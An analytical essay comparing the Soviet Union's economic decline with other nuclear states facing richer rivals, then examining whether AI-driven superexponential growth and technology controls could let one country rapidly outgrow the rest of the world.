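The residual is the part of a country's growth that the listed factors do not explain. A large negative residual means a country grew much more slowly than others with similar schooling and investment. Small, poor countries have erratic growth, so Easterly and Fischer corrected for that before ranking the Soviet record the world's worst.

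The blog Nintil puts the shortfall at 2.43 percentage points a year and attributes it to central planning. But the shortfall is a regression residual, so it includes the effects of everything the regression leaves out, such as bad data and the cost of the armed forces. Easterly and Fischer therefore tested military spending separately and found that its effect was not very statistically significant. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), they conclude that defence "modestly contributed" to the debacle. Simon reports in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition* that they did not think excessive military spending could plausibly explain a record as extreme as the Soviet one.

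Their own explanation was that Soviet factories were unusually bad at replacing workers with machines. In the growth formula used earlier, capital has a fixed weight, a, and on that assumption most of the slowdown appears as falling productivity. Easterly and Fischer let the weight change. If technology stays the same, a is proportional to

(K/Y)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/Y is capital per unit of output and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily capital can replace labour. A fixed weight corresponds to σ = 1. Easterly and Fischer estimated about 0.37, which makes the exponent roughly −1.7. Doubling the capital behind each unit of output would then cut the weight of capital by about 70 per cent. Soviet planners kept adding machines, and each addition did less. On this account productivity grew at a roughly constant rate throughout, and Japan and South Korea relied just as heavily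 on investment without suffering as much from it.

This part of the study has not held up well. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in the equation. Easterly and Fischer had allowed productivity to grow at a different rate in each decade, but their method also made the level of technology jump between decades. Saul shows that correcting the error raises the elasticity to 0.75, with yearly productivity growth falling from 2.9 per cent in the 1950s to −0.14 per cent in 1980–87. Beare thought the data were too poor to support almost any conclusion about the elasticity. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but maintained that a modified model still gave a low figure. The comparison between countries did not depend on this equation, so the error does not affect the finding about the worst growth in the world.

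The timing of the slowdown also counts against defence spending as its main cause. Harrison (1998), in *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985*, attributes the slowdown of the 1950s and 1960s to the end of recovery from the Second World War, and finds a clear break in the productivity trend only in the 1970s. Apart from a permanent loss in the war, output per head grew by 3.6 per cent a year from 1928 to 1974, and then by no more than half a per cent a year until 1985. According to the later CIA calculations that Trachtenberg cites, military spending grew slightly more slowly than the economy in the 1970s. A military burden that hardly changed is unlikely to have caused such a sharp break, unless it became harder to bear as the supply of new workers dried up.

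The best counter-argument is that the military may have had the best engineers, in which case its share of the budget understates what civilian industry lost. The economic historian Robert Allen blames the slowdown on bad investment decisions and on the diversion of research to the military. Against this, another post on Nintil quotes a summary of Easterly and Fischer's work, according to which civilian research increased substantially between 1959 and 1984. But civilian research could have grown even with worse researchers, so Allen could still be partly right.

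A rough calculation shows how much was at stake. Suppose the Soviet Union had moved 10 per cent of its output from defence to investment, a cut of half to two-thirds in its military spending. The effect on growth is approximately

extra growth = share of output moved × yearly return on the investment

If each 100 roubles of new investment added 3 to 5 roubles to yearly output, annual growth would have risen by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The American economy was growing about one point faster, so this enormous cut would have closed a third to a half of the gap in growth rates. Over ten years, a Soviet economy that started at 57 per cent of American output would have fallen to 53 or 54 per cent instead of 52.

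Closing the gap completely would have required a return of 10 per cent, which is hard to believe of an economy where much new investment already achieved so little. If Easterly and Fischer are right about substitution, adding still more machines would have lowered the return. By Allen's argument, however, engineers released from weapons work might have raised it.

Soviet citizens would have noticed the difference more if the money had gone to them. If households consumed half of national output, an extra 10 per cent of output would have raised their consumption by a fifth, a large gain for people who had to queue for goods. But it would have been a one-time gain that left the growth rate unchanged.

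These results fit the growth-gap view better than the overspending view. Military competition made the Soviet Union poorer and less able to cope with a crisis, but most of the gap with the United States would have remained without it. The results also support part of the view that the arsenal worked, because the nuclear deterrent was among the cheaper things Moscow was trying to maintain. If Soviet leaders had fully trusted their missiles, they could have saved a great deal on tanks and still fallen further behind the American economy.

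## How other nuclear states with weaker economies have fared

By the CIA's estimates, the Soviet economy was still more than half the size of the American economy in 1985. Several other nuclear states have faced rivals with a much larger economic lead, some for decades, and none has broken up.

Economists compare economies either at market exchange rates, which show what each country could buy abroad, or by purchasing power, which corrects for lower prices at home. Purchasing power is the better guide to how many soldiers and shells a government can pay for, and the CIA's Soviet percentages are closer to that method. The table gives both measures where possible. Most current figures are International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2026. The Cold War figures come from Angus Maddison's historical estimates, which put Soviet output lower than the CIA's do, at 43 per cent of American output in 1973.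 The East German figure is a rough guess, based on a population about a quarter of West Germany's and output per worker that was probably well under half of West Germany's.

| State and period | Main rival | Output as a share of the rival's | Lost | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, since 1991 | United States | 9% at exchange rates, 23% by purchasing power (2026) | Former allies to NATO, much of its rank | Independence, the state |
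| North Korea, since its first test in 2006 | South Korea | 1.8% (2025) | Nothing on the scale of losses | Regime, state, Chinese alliance |
| Pakistan, since its first tests in 1998 | India | 11% at exchange rates, 9% by purchasing power (2026) | An elected government, to its own army in 1999 | Independence, the state |
| Britain, since its first test in 1952 | Soviet Union, then Russia | 68% (1950), 46% (1989); now 149% at exchange rates, 63% by purchasing power | Most of its empire, much of its rank; gave way to American pressure over Suez | Regime, state, allies |
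| France, since its first test in 1960 | Soviet Union, then Russia | 43% (1950), 49% (1989); now 124% at exchange rates, 63% by purchasing power | Algeria and most of its African empire | Regime, state, allies |
| China, 1964–78 | United States | 21% (1973); now 66% at exchange rates, 136% by purchasing power | Nothing on the scale; the Soviet alliance had already failed | Regime, state |
| East Germany, 1949–90 (no nuclear weapons) | West Germany | Roughly 10% (1989) | Soviet backing, regime, state | Nothing on the scale |
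| Cuba, since 1959 (no nuclear weapons) | United States | Under 1% on every estimate | Soviet backing | Regime, state |
| Vietnam, since 1976 (no nuclear weapons) | China | 2.5% at exchange rates, 5% by purchasing power (2026) | Soviet backing | Regime, state |

### Russia since 1991

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy was about fifteen times the size of Russia's. The ratio moves with the rouble. It was about 13.5 in 2024 and is about 11 on forecasts for 2026, although Russia's real economy cannot have caught up that quickly. Measured by purchasing power, the American economy is a little over four times as large. Russia fared worst in the 1990s. *Output-side Real GDP at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Russian Federation*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows output falling by 41 per cent between 1990 and 1997. In 1996 separatists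 in Chechnya, a republic of about a million people, forced the Russian army out, and Moscow had to fight a second war to retake it. By 2004 NATO had taken in Moscow's former allies in Eastern Europe and the three Baltic republics.

Yet the much richer countries opposing Russia still face the limit on leverage that Winter-Levy describes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, NATO governments armed Ukraine and froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves, but they refused to send troops to fight or to shoot down Russian aircraft. President Joe Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. By contrast, NATO bombed Serbia, which had no nuclear weapons, for eleven weeks in 1999 over Kosovo.

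Russia's opponents could go fairly far without provoking a nuclear response. Its nuclear arsenal did not keep Finland and Sweden out of NATO. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers of the kind that carry Russian nuclear weapons. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in response to either attack. It has been able to fight a war it chose without fighting NATO, which is a considerable benefit, but it has not recovered the allies or the rank that Moscow lost in 1989–91.

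### North Korea

North Korea has survived a far larger economic gap with the South than the Soviet Union ever faced with the United States. The Korea Times (2026) reports an estimate by the Bank of Korea, the South's central bank, that the North's national income in 2025 was 1.8 per cent of the South's, or about one fifty-sixth. Income per person was about 3.6 per cent of the Southern level. The gap in national income has narrowed slightly from 59.8 to one in 2023 and 58.4 to one in 2024, the ratios given in KEI's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. These numbers are very rough. Randall Jones points out in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea’s Economic Recovery* that the North has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s, and the Bank of Korea has to value the North's output at South Korean prices. A United Nations estimate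 of the North's income for 2024 is about half as large, which would make the gap more than a hundred to one.

North Korea's arsenal cannot explain all of this record, because the country did not test a bomb until October 2006. By then the country had survived the end of Soviet aid and a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site and held back largely because of the damage a conventional war would do to Seoul. China has had a defence treaty with the North since 1961 and accounted for 98 per cent of its official trade in 2024. Jones attributes most of the growth in 2025 to Chinese trade and to weapons production for Russia, which supplies food, oil and weapons technology in return.

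Kim Jong Un gives nuclear weapons much of the credit for his regime's survival. In March 2026 he told the North Korean parliament that the country had been right to prioritize "getting a security guarantee of our own". An American attack is probably much less likely now than in 1994. But the regime survived for fifteen years after the Soviet collapse without a bomb, relying on Chinese support, artillery and repression.

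### Pakistan, Britain, France and Maoist China

Pakistan comes closest to a before-and-after test. In 1971, when it had no nuclear weapons, Indian troops helped East Pakistan become Bangladesh, and Pakistan lost more than half its people. It has suffered nothing comparable since its nuclear tests in 1998, although India's economy is now nine times the size of Pakistan's. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the ceasefire line in Kashmir near Kargil, and India drove them back without crossing the line. India bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019, and in May 2025 it struck targets across the country, including air bases, during four days of fighting, but it did not send in an army either time. The comparison is imperfect because East Pakistan was a thousand miles from the rest of the country and already in revolt, which made it unusually easy to detach. Still, India has been more careful with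 a nuclear Pakistan than its economic lead would suggest.

Britain's relative economic decline was steeper than the Soviet Union's. By Maddison's figures, British output fell from 68 per cent of the Soviet level in 1950 to 45 per cent in 1973. Britain thus lost 23 percentage points against its main military rival, while the Soviet Union lost about five against the United States in the decade before Gorbachev. Britain gave up most of its empire in those years, but its political system and alliances were never in serious danger, for the obvious reason that the United States was on its side.

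American support also gave Washington leverage over Britain. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States refused to support the pound while British troops stayed, and the troops left by the end of the year. Britain had been a nuclear power for four years, but its weapons did not protect it from financial pressure, just as Soviet weapons did not help Gorbachev when he needed Western money in January 1991.

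France shows that a nuclear state can lose territory without economic decline. French output tripled between 1950 and 1973, growing slightly faster than the Soviet Union's. Yet France left Algeria in 1962, two years after testing its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert. French law treated northern Algeria as part of France itself, so this was closer to losing a Soviet republic than to losing a colony. The war there had already brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958. Neither wealth nor nuclear weapons could make Algerians want to be French, but the French state survived both shocks, and its wealth made recovery easier.

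China tested its first bomb in 1964, when it was very poor and had quarrelled with both superpowers. Five years later, during border clashes, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not strike, partly because of China's small arsenal, but also because it faced the prospect of a land war with the world's most populous country and had received a discouraging reply from the Americans.

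China is also the only state in the table that was far behind and then caught up. By purchasing power, its economy grew from about a fifth the size of America's in 1973 to a third larger than America's in 2026. An arsenal that prevents conquest gives a state time to change its economic system, and this may be its most valuable benefit to a country that is losing an economic competition. The Soviet Union had the same opportunity but chose reforms that failed. Vietnam, however, managed a similar change without nuclear weapons.

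### Communist states without nuclear weapons

If nuclear weapons explained which communist states survived, those without them should have fared worse than those with them, as East Germany did. It had several hundred thousand Soviet troops on its soil and a Soviet nuclear guarantee, but neither helped once Moscow had decided not to shoot at demonstrators.

Vietnam and Cuba also lost Soviet support, but their governments survived. Vietnam began market reforms in 1986, withdrew its army from Cambodia in 1989 and made peace with China and the United States. Its Communist Party still governs. Nuclear weapons might have been useful to Vietnam, which China invaded in 1979, but it managed with an experienced army and a Soviet treaty.

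Cuba is a harder test, because its rival is next door and the pressure has never stopped. In 2026 it increased. AP's *Cuba says US sanctions are blocking its efforts to open the economy* (2026) describes sweeping reforms to encourage private investment, which Washington had demanded, followed by more sanctions. In November the Cuban foreign minister called an American fuel blockade an act of war and said talks had achieved little, according to Cubadebate's *Bruno Rodríguez* (2026), a report in the Cuban state media. He was still willing to negotiate, though not about political change. Miguel Díaz-Canel remained president at the start of December. So a state with less than 1 per cent of its rival's output has given ground on economic policy and kept its regime, at least so far. (Cuba owes something to other people's warheads. In 1962 the United States promised not to invade the island if the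 Soviet Union removed its nuclear missiles.)

In early 1989 communist parties ruled fifteen states, leaving out Afghanistan, Cambodia and several African governments that called themselves Marxist. Two of the fifteen had nuclear weapons, and one of them, China, still has a communist government. So do four of the thirteen that had none: Cuba, Vietnam, Laos and North Korea. If chance alone had picked the five survivors, the probability of finding at least one nuclear state among them would have been

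1 − (10/15 × 9/14) ≈ 0.57

The record is therefore about what we would expect if nuclear weapons had no effect on whether a communist government lasts. But fifteen cases are far too few to rule out an effect, especially since each revolution in 1989 encouraged the next.

Of the ten states whose communist governments fell, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia later broke up. These were the only three that were federations of national republics, and only the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. This supports Beissinger and Hale, who explain the Soviet break-up by the relations between the republics and the central government.

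The evidence that arsenals prevent conquest is better, but also limited. Nobody has conquered a nuclear state, but conquest has been rare since 1945 even among states without nuclear weapons. Governments also tend to build bombs because they expect to be attacked, so simply comparing nuclear states with others may understate how much the weapons help. Support from outside patrons can have the opposite effect, making the weapons seem more helpful than they are. Britain had the United States, North Korea had China, and Pakistan has borrowed from China and the International Monetary Fund. The Soviet Union was itself a patron, and no richer state had an interest in keeping it a superpower.

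### Whether it matters what a state has promised

The Soviet Union also differed from most of these states in its ambitions. The Soviet Communist Party had promised to overtake the United States, and it claimed to represent the economic system that would replace capitalism everywhere. Britain's parliamentary government did not depend on outproducing other countries for its legitimacy. Perhaps being outcompeted is fatal mainly to states whose legitimacy depends on winning.

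Nau (2001), in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, gives this idea some theoretical support. He criticises the historian Paul Kennedy's explanation that great powers decline because of military overstretch. Nau argues that states also compete to motivate their own citizens, and that arms and wealth are useless to a government whose people will not fight for it. The military balance between the superpowers changed little after 1970, but Soviet citizens lost faith in communist institutions and in 1991 would not take up arms to save their government. He concludes that relative legitimacy did more than relative military capability to end the Cold War, although the nuclear balance helped keep that competition peaceful. He also notes that Russia kept declining after it had shed the cost of its empire, which is evidence against overstretch as the sole cause.

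The weakness of this argument is that it is easy to infer a government's legitimacy from the outcome. Nau's own forecasts show how hard it is to judge in advance. In 2001 he thought it quite possible that China would fall further behind because it had put off domestic reform, but China then had one of the fastest periods of growth in history. A fair test has to be based on what each government had promised before anyone knew the outcome.

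East Germany fits the hypothesis well. It had no national identity of its own and could only justify its existence as the better of two German states, but most of its citizens could see on West German television that it was the worse one. Cuba fits as the opposite case. In December 2026 Díaz-Canel said the island had paid a "very high price" for defending its sovereignty (Godoy 2026, *Cuba*). A government that asks for loyalty on those grounds can present poverty as proof of its courage. Pakistan's army similarly justifies its power by holding India off, which it can do even if Pakistan never catches up economically.

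Other cases fit this explanation badly. Mao promised in 1957 that China would overtake Britain in steel production within fifteen years, and the campaign that followed caused a famine in which tens of millions died, but his party stayed in power. North Korea claimed for decades to be the rightful government of the whole peninsula while South Korea's economy grew to more than fifty times the size of its own. Kim Jong Un gave up the goal of unification only around the start of 2024. In 2021 his party congress admitted that its latest economic plan had failed, with no visible effect on his position. Poland's communists had never staked their rule on beating the West, yet they were among the first to lose power.

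Whether a government survived its failed promises seems to have depended on whether people could compare their lives with the rival's and whether the government was prepared to shoot. North Koreans who watch South Korean television risk prison or worse. On 4 June 1989, Polish voters humiliated their government in an election it had agreed to hold, while the Chinese army was killing protesters in Beijing. Soviet leaders had let their citizens make the comparison through glasnost, and after Tbilisi they were reluctant to use force on the scale China did.

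The hypothesis probably explains why decline became a political crisis in Moscow when a similar or larger decline did not become one in London. It is much less reliable for predicting which regimes fall. It also suggests that China may be more exposed than it was under Mao, because its Communist Party now bases much of its claim to rule on rising prosperity and a promise of "national rejuvenation" by 2049. However, prosperity can keep rising in a country that is falling behind its rivals, and it is unclear whether Chinese citizens would judge their government by prosperity or by rejuvenation.

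## Whether AI-driven growth would open the gap faster

A country can grow richer every year and still shrink relative to a rival that grows faster. If the leader grows at a yearly rate g and its rival at a rate h, the rival's output as a share of the leader's will halve after

ln 2 ÷ ln((1 + g)/(1 + h)) years

Suppose the rival's economy grows by 3 per cent a year. If the leader's grows by 4 per cent, the rival's economy halves relative to the leader's in about 72 years. If the leader's grows by 13 per cent, this takes seven and a half years, and at 30 per cent about three. The two higher rates come from different views of how AI will affect growth. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, the fastest scenario that the economist Charles Jones considers has growth rising to 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent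 by then, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

China's economy is about 36 per cent larger than America's by purchasing power. The Soviet economy peaked at 57 per cent of American output. If China grew by 3 per cent a year, its economy would fall to that share in about 90 years with American growth at 4 per cent, nine years at 13 per cent and less than four years at 30 per cent.

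The Soviet Union lost ground slowly, by roughly five percentage points in the decade before Gorbachev took office, so rapid relative decline cannot have brought it down. Its slow decline turned into a crisis because the empire was expensive and Gorbachev's reforms went wrong. If the leader grew at 13 per cent and the rival at 3, the same loss would take one year, but the leader's faster growth would not reproduce either condition.

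Speed could still matter, because it leaves less time to respond. Gorbachev spent about three years on milder remedies before the great retreat began in 1988. A country that lost half its relative size during a delay that long would start its retreat from a much weaker position.

### How growth could feed on itself

The researcher Tom Davidson makes the clearest argument that AI could produce such speeds, and that one country could keep the benefit, in his essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all the world's output without attacking anyone. That would be a peaceful route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to allow complete world domination. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative.

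In an ordinary economy, investment adds machines but not workers, the limit Soviet planners ran into. If AI and robots could do all the mental and physical work that people do, investment would add labour too. More output would pay for more artificial workers, who would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise as the economy grew, a pattern called superexponential growth.

Davidson illustrates it with a formula in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

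Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is starting output, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The table shows two countries with starting outputs of 1 and 0.8, using k = 0.05.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Rival as a share of leader | Leader's growth rate | Rival's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.33 | 67% | 10% | 7% |
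| 15 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 19 | 20 | 3.33 | 17% | 100% | 17% |

By year 19 the rival produces four times as much as when it started, but its share of the leader's output has fallen from 80 per cent to 17. Most of the loss comes late, and for the first ten years the decline looks fairly gentle. (The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so it can only describe growth until physical limits slow it down.)

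The rival in this example follows the same path as the leader, five years behind. The leader reaches an output of 2 in year 10, and the rival reaches it in year 15. The lag stays at five years, but five years of growth makes a much larger difference in output as growth speeds up.

The Western alliance's threefold economic lead over the Warsaw Pact hardly changed between 1960 and 1980. It would have widened if economies had grown faster simply because they were larger. The Soviet case therefore offers no evidence for Davidson's mechanism, which depends on AI removing a limit that every economy has faced so far.

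### Why a leader would have to prevent copying

The formula treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade draw on each other's output, so the relevant size is the trading bloc's. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and all other countries could in principle trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

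He thinks the United States might get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. American output could rise eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from one third to eight thirds, which would make the American share 73 per cent. The share itself cannot rise eightfold because it starts at 25 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

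No country makes everything it needs, however. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to replace it. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards, and could use the threat of a break to get better terms. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

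This reply depends on everyone suffering equally, which is doubtful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* notes that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the advanced chip market, relies heavily on China for critical minerals. A leader that lost an input it could not replace might also lose its majority.

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson does not find this very worrying for a would-be leader, because a shared ideology might hold a bloc together and a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

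He takes copying much more seriously. Followers can imitate technology that a leader has to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training techniques. Anyone who sells access to an AI system also lets foreign developers train their own models on its answers.

Selling AI abroad would spread physical technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by combining their systems with foreign plants. Davidson expects workers in Germany to follow instructions from American AI to build better robots with German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. Berliner's point that technical knowledge travels best with people makes this more plausible, because an AI system can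 explain a process as a visiting engineer would, and a company can use it in a thousand factories at once.

To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that would make Americans richer, including sales to other democracies. Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He sees two main ways this could happen. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to control trade, or, more likely, the United States and its allies might extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

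Some of Davidson's critics think copying would be too slow to matter. People need months or years to reverse-engineer a product and start making their own. If AI sped up one country's progress a hundredfold, foreign engineers working at human speed would finish their copy long after the product was obsolete. Spying would also become harder once AI systems did the research and few people knew the secrets. On this view, even a fairly small country could outgrow the world if it had a lead of some months and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

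Whether this is right depends on what AI the follower has. If its systems are nearly as good as the leader's, they can speed up copying as well as invention. If they are six months behind at a time of very rapid progress, they may be nearly useless for the purpose. The cost of a lag depends on how fast the leader's output doubles:

follower's output ÷ leader's output = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

If both economies grow at 3 per cent a year, a follower three months behind has 99 per cent of the leader's output. At 30 per cent a year it has 94 per cent. If output doubles every year it has 84 per cent, and if output doubles every month it has an eighth. The critics are therefore right that a short lag could be decisive, but only at growth rates far beyond anything on record.

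### What growth models and forecasters expect

Economists disagree about whether growth rates like these are possible. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth slows as new ideas get harder to find, but two feedback loops speed it up: better technology makes research faster, and higher output funds more of it. Growth becomes superexponential if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point where the equations give infinite output.

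Six years is probably too soon. Models of this kind usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this, because researchers can divide a problem only so far before some have to wait for others' results. Its author still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

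Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a much more cautious result by treating production as a chain of tasks that all have to happen. In the simplest version,

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Yᵢ is the output of each task and σ, which is below 1, measures how well one task can replace another. Suppose σ is 0.5 and production takes ten equal tasks. If machines become infinitely good at five of them, total output only doubles, as long as the workers stay where they are. With nine tasks automated it rises tenfold. Output becomes unlimited only when machines can do the tenth. Jones and Tonetti call the remaining human tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix at lightning speed while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Soviet factories had a similar problem,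 because extra machines could not easily replace their workers.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data since 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Their historical measurements are shaky because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". But their main disagreement with Davidson and colleagues is about how soon machines will take over the last few tasks, and data from before 2023 cannot settle that.

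Forecasters mostly agree with the cautious models. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The median forecast in every group was American growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with a typical long-run forecast of 1.7 per cent. If AI progress is rapid, the experts expect about 4 per cent.

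According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists in the survey were slightly more cautious than the experts as a whole. They put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14 per cent. In that case they expected growth of 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range for 2050 of 1 to 7 per cent. Many noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others pointed to shortages of chips and power, and to the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy.

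The table shows what such rates would do to a rival that kept growing at 3 per cent.

| Forecast | Leader's growth | Years until the rival's relative size halves |
|---|---|---|
| Median in Karger and colleagues' survey | 2.5% | Never; the rival catches up |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 143 |
| Top of the economists' 80% range | 7% | 18 |
| Jones's fastest scenario | 13% | 7.5 |
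| Bayesian Investor | 30% | 3 |

A forecast of 3.5 per cent looks low for the world the survey describes, in which robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people and AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Few weak links would remain to hold back growth. But companies would need years to build the robots, and the economists may have had that delay in mind. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about when it would arrive. So faster technical progress since the survey closed in February 2026 would not resolve most of the dispute.

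The assumption that the rival stays at 3 per cent is just as important as the leader's growth rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports expert forecasts of growth in both advanced and developing economies, collected in June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected growth in 2050 of 5 per cent in advanced economies and about 6 per cent in developing ones. The International Monetary Fund counts China and Russia as developing. If they match that group's average, they would still gain on the United States under rapid AI progress, though more slowly than in the past. The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 per cent in advanced economies and at least 11 per cent in developing ones, so the panel did not expect even very fast growth to be confined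 to the leaders.

### How large the lead was in late 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's November estimate. Part of that growth was spending on AI infrastructure, which counts as output even if it never pays off. Output per hour better indicates whether AI is making workers more productive, and it was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that American productivity had improved four or five years before and that generative AI was not the reason. None of this is evidence of explosive growth, though superexponential growth would also look unremarkable at first.

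The White House has raised the possibility that AI could open a lasting gap between countries. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) asks whether AI could repeat the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, asked the same question three months later. The January paper lists estimates of AI's effect on the level of output, ranging from about 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent. It mostly leaves out AI that could do everything people can, but cites a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson in which such AI raises growth to 45 per cent a year.

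Even some of the more ordinary estimates of AI-driven growth could produce a decline on the Soviet scale. The Soviet economy fell from 57 to 52 per cent of American output, losing about 9 per cent of its relative size. A rival would lose about as much if AI raised American output by 10 per cent over ten years and the rival got no benefit at all. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate for the United States, 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years, is far too low to cause such a decline. Another estimate in the paper, 20 to 45 per cent, would cause a much larger one. But the rival would have to miss the benefit entirely, which looks unlikely at present.

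One reason is that rivals' AI is not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far models that anyone can download lag. He took the best such model's score on an index of tests and looked up when a company's publicly available model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Earlier leading downloadable models were about two to six months behind when they were released, with no clear trend.

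Other estimates of the Chinese lag are longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month estimate from Mozilla. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months and blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on training models on rivals' answers. All of these figures may understate the gap, because companies often have better models that they have not released. Those unreleased models would matter most if automated research compressed years of progress into months or less, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues it could.

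A copied model is also of limited use without chips to run it. If AI becomes a kind of workforce, its size will depend on computing power, and a country with a tenth of the chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025. This figure is uncertain because the underlying data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, but the Chinese state was spending an estimated $56 billion in 2025. China's lag in computing power is probably a greater obstacle than its lag in models.

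China also has advantages. It generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and Chinese organisations employ about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 32 per cent at American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the countries that build the best models may not gain the most from them. In Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest rates of AI use, while the United States ranked 24th.

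### Technology controls then and now

Western governments have tried before to keep technology from a nuclear-armed rival. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The lists included computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery.

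CoCom's export controls probably slowed the Soviet Union down. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares them with today's controls on China, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls. He thought that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let Soviet engineers catch up faster than expected in military uses of microchips. The Soviet government lobbied hard against the controls. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* treats this lobbying as perhaps the best indirect evidence that the controls hurt the Soviet Union.

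Export controls also leaked. Soviet agents smuggled computers and engineers took them apart, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* argues that the embargo made them good at both. In the most notorious breach, the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, which it used to make much quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered the change in 1987. The quieter submarines were harder to track, which strengthened the Soviet nuclear deterrent.

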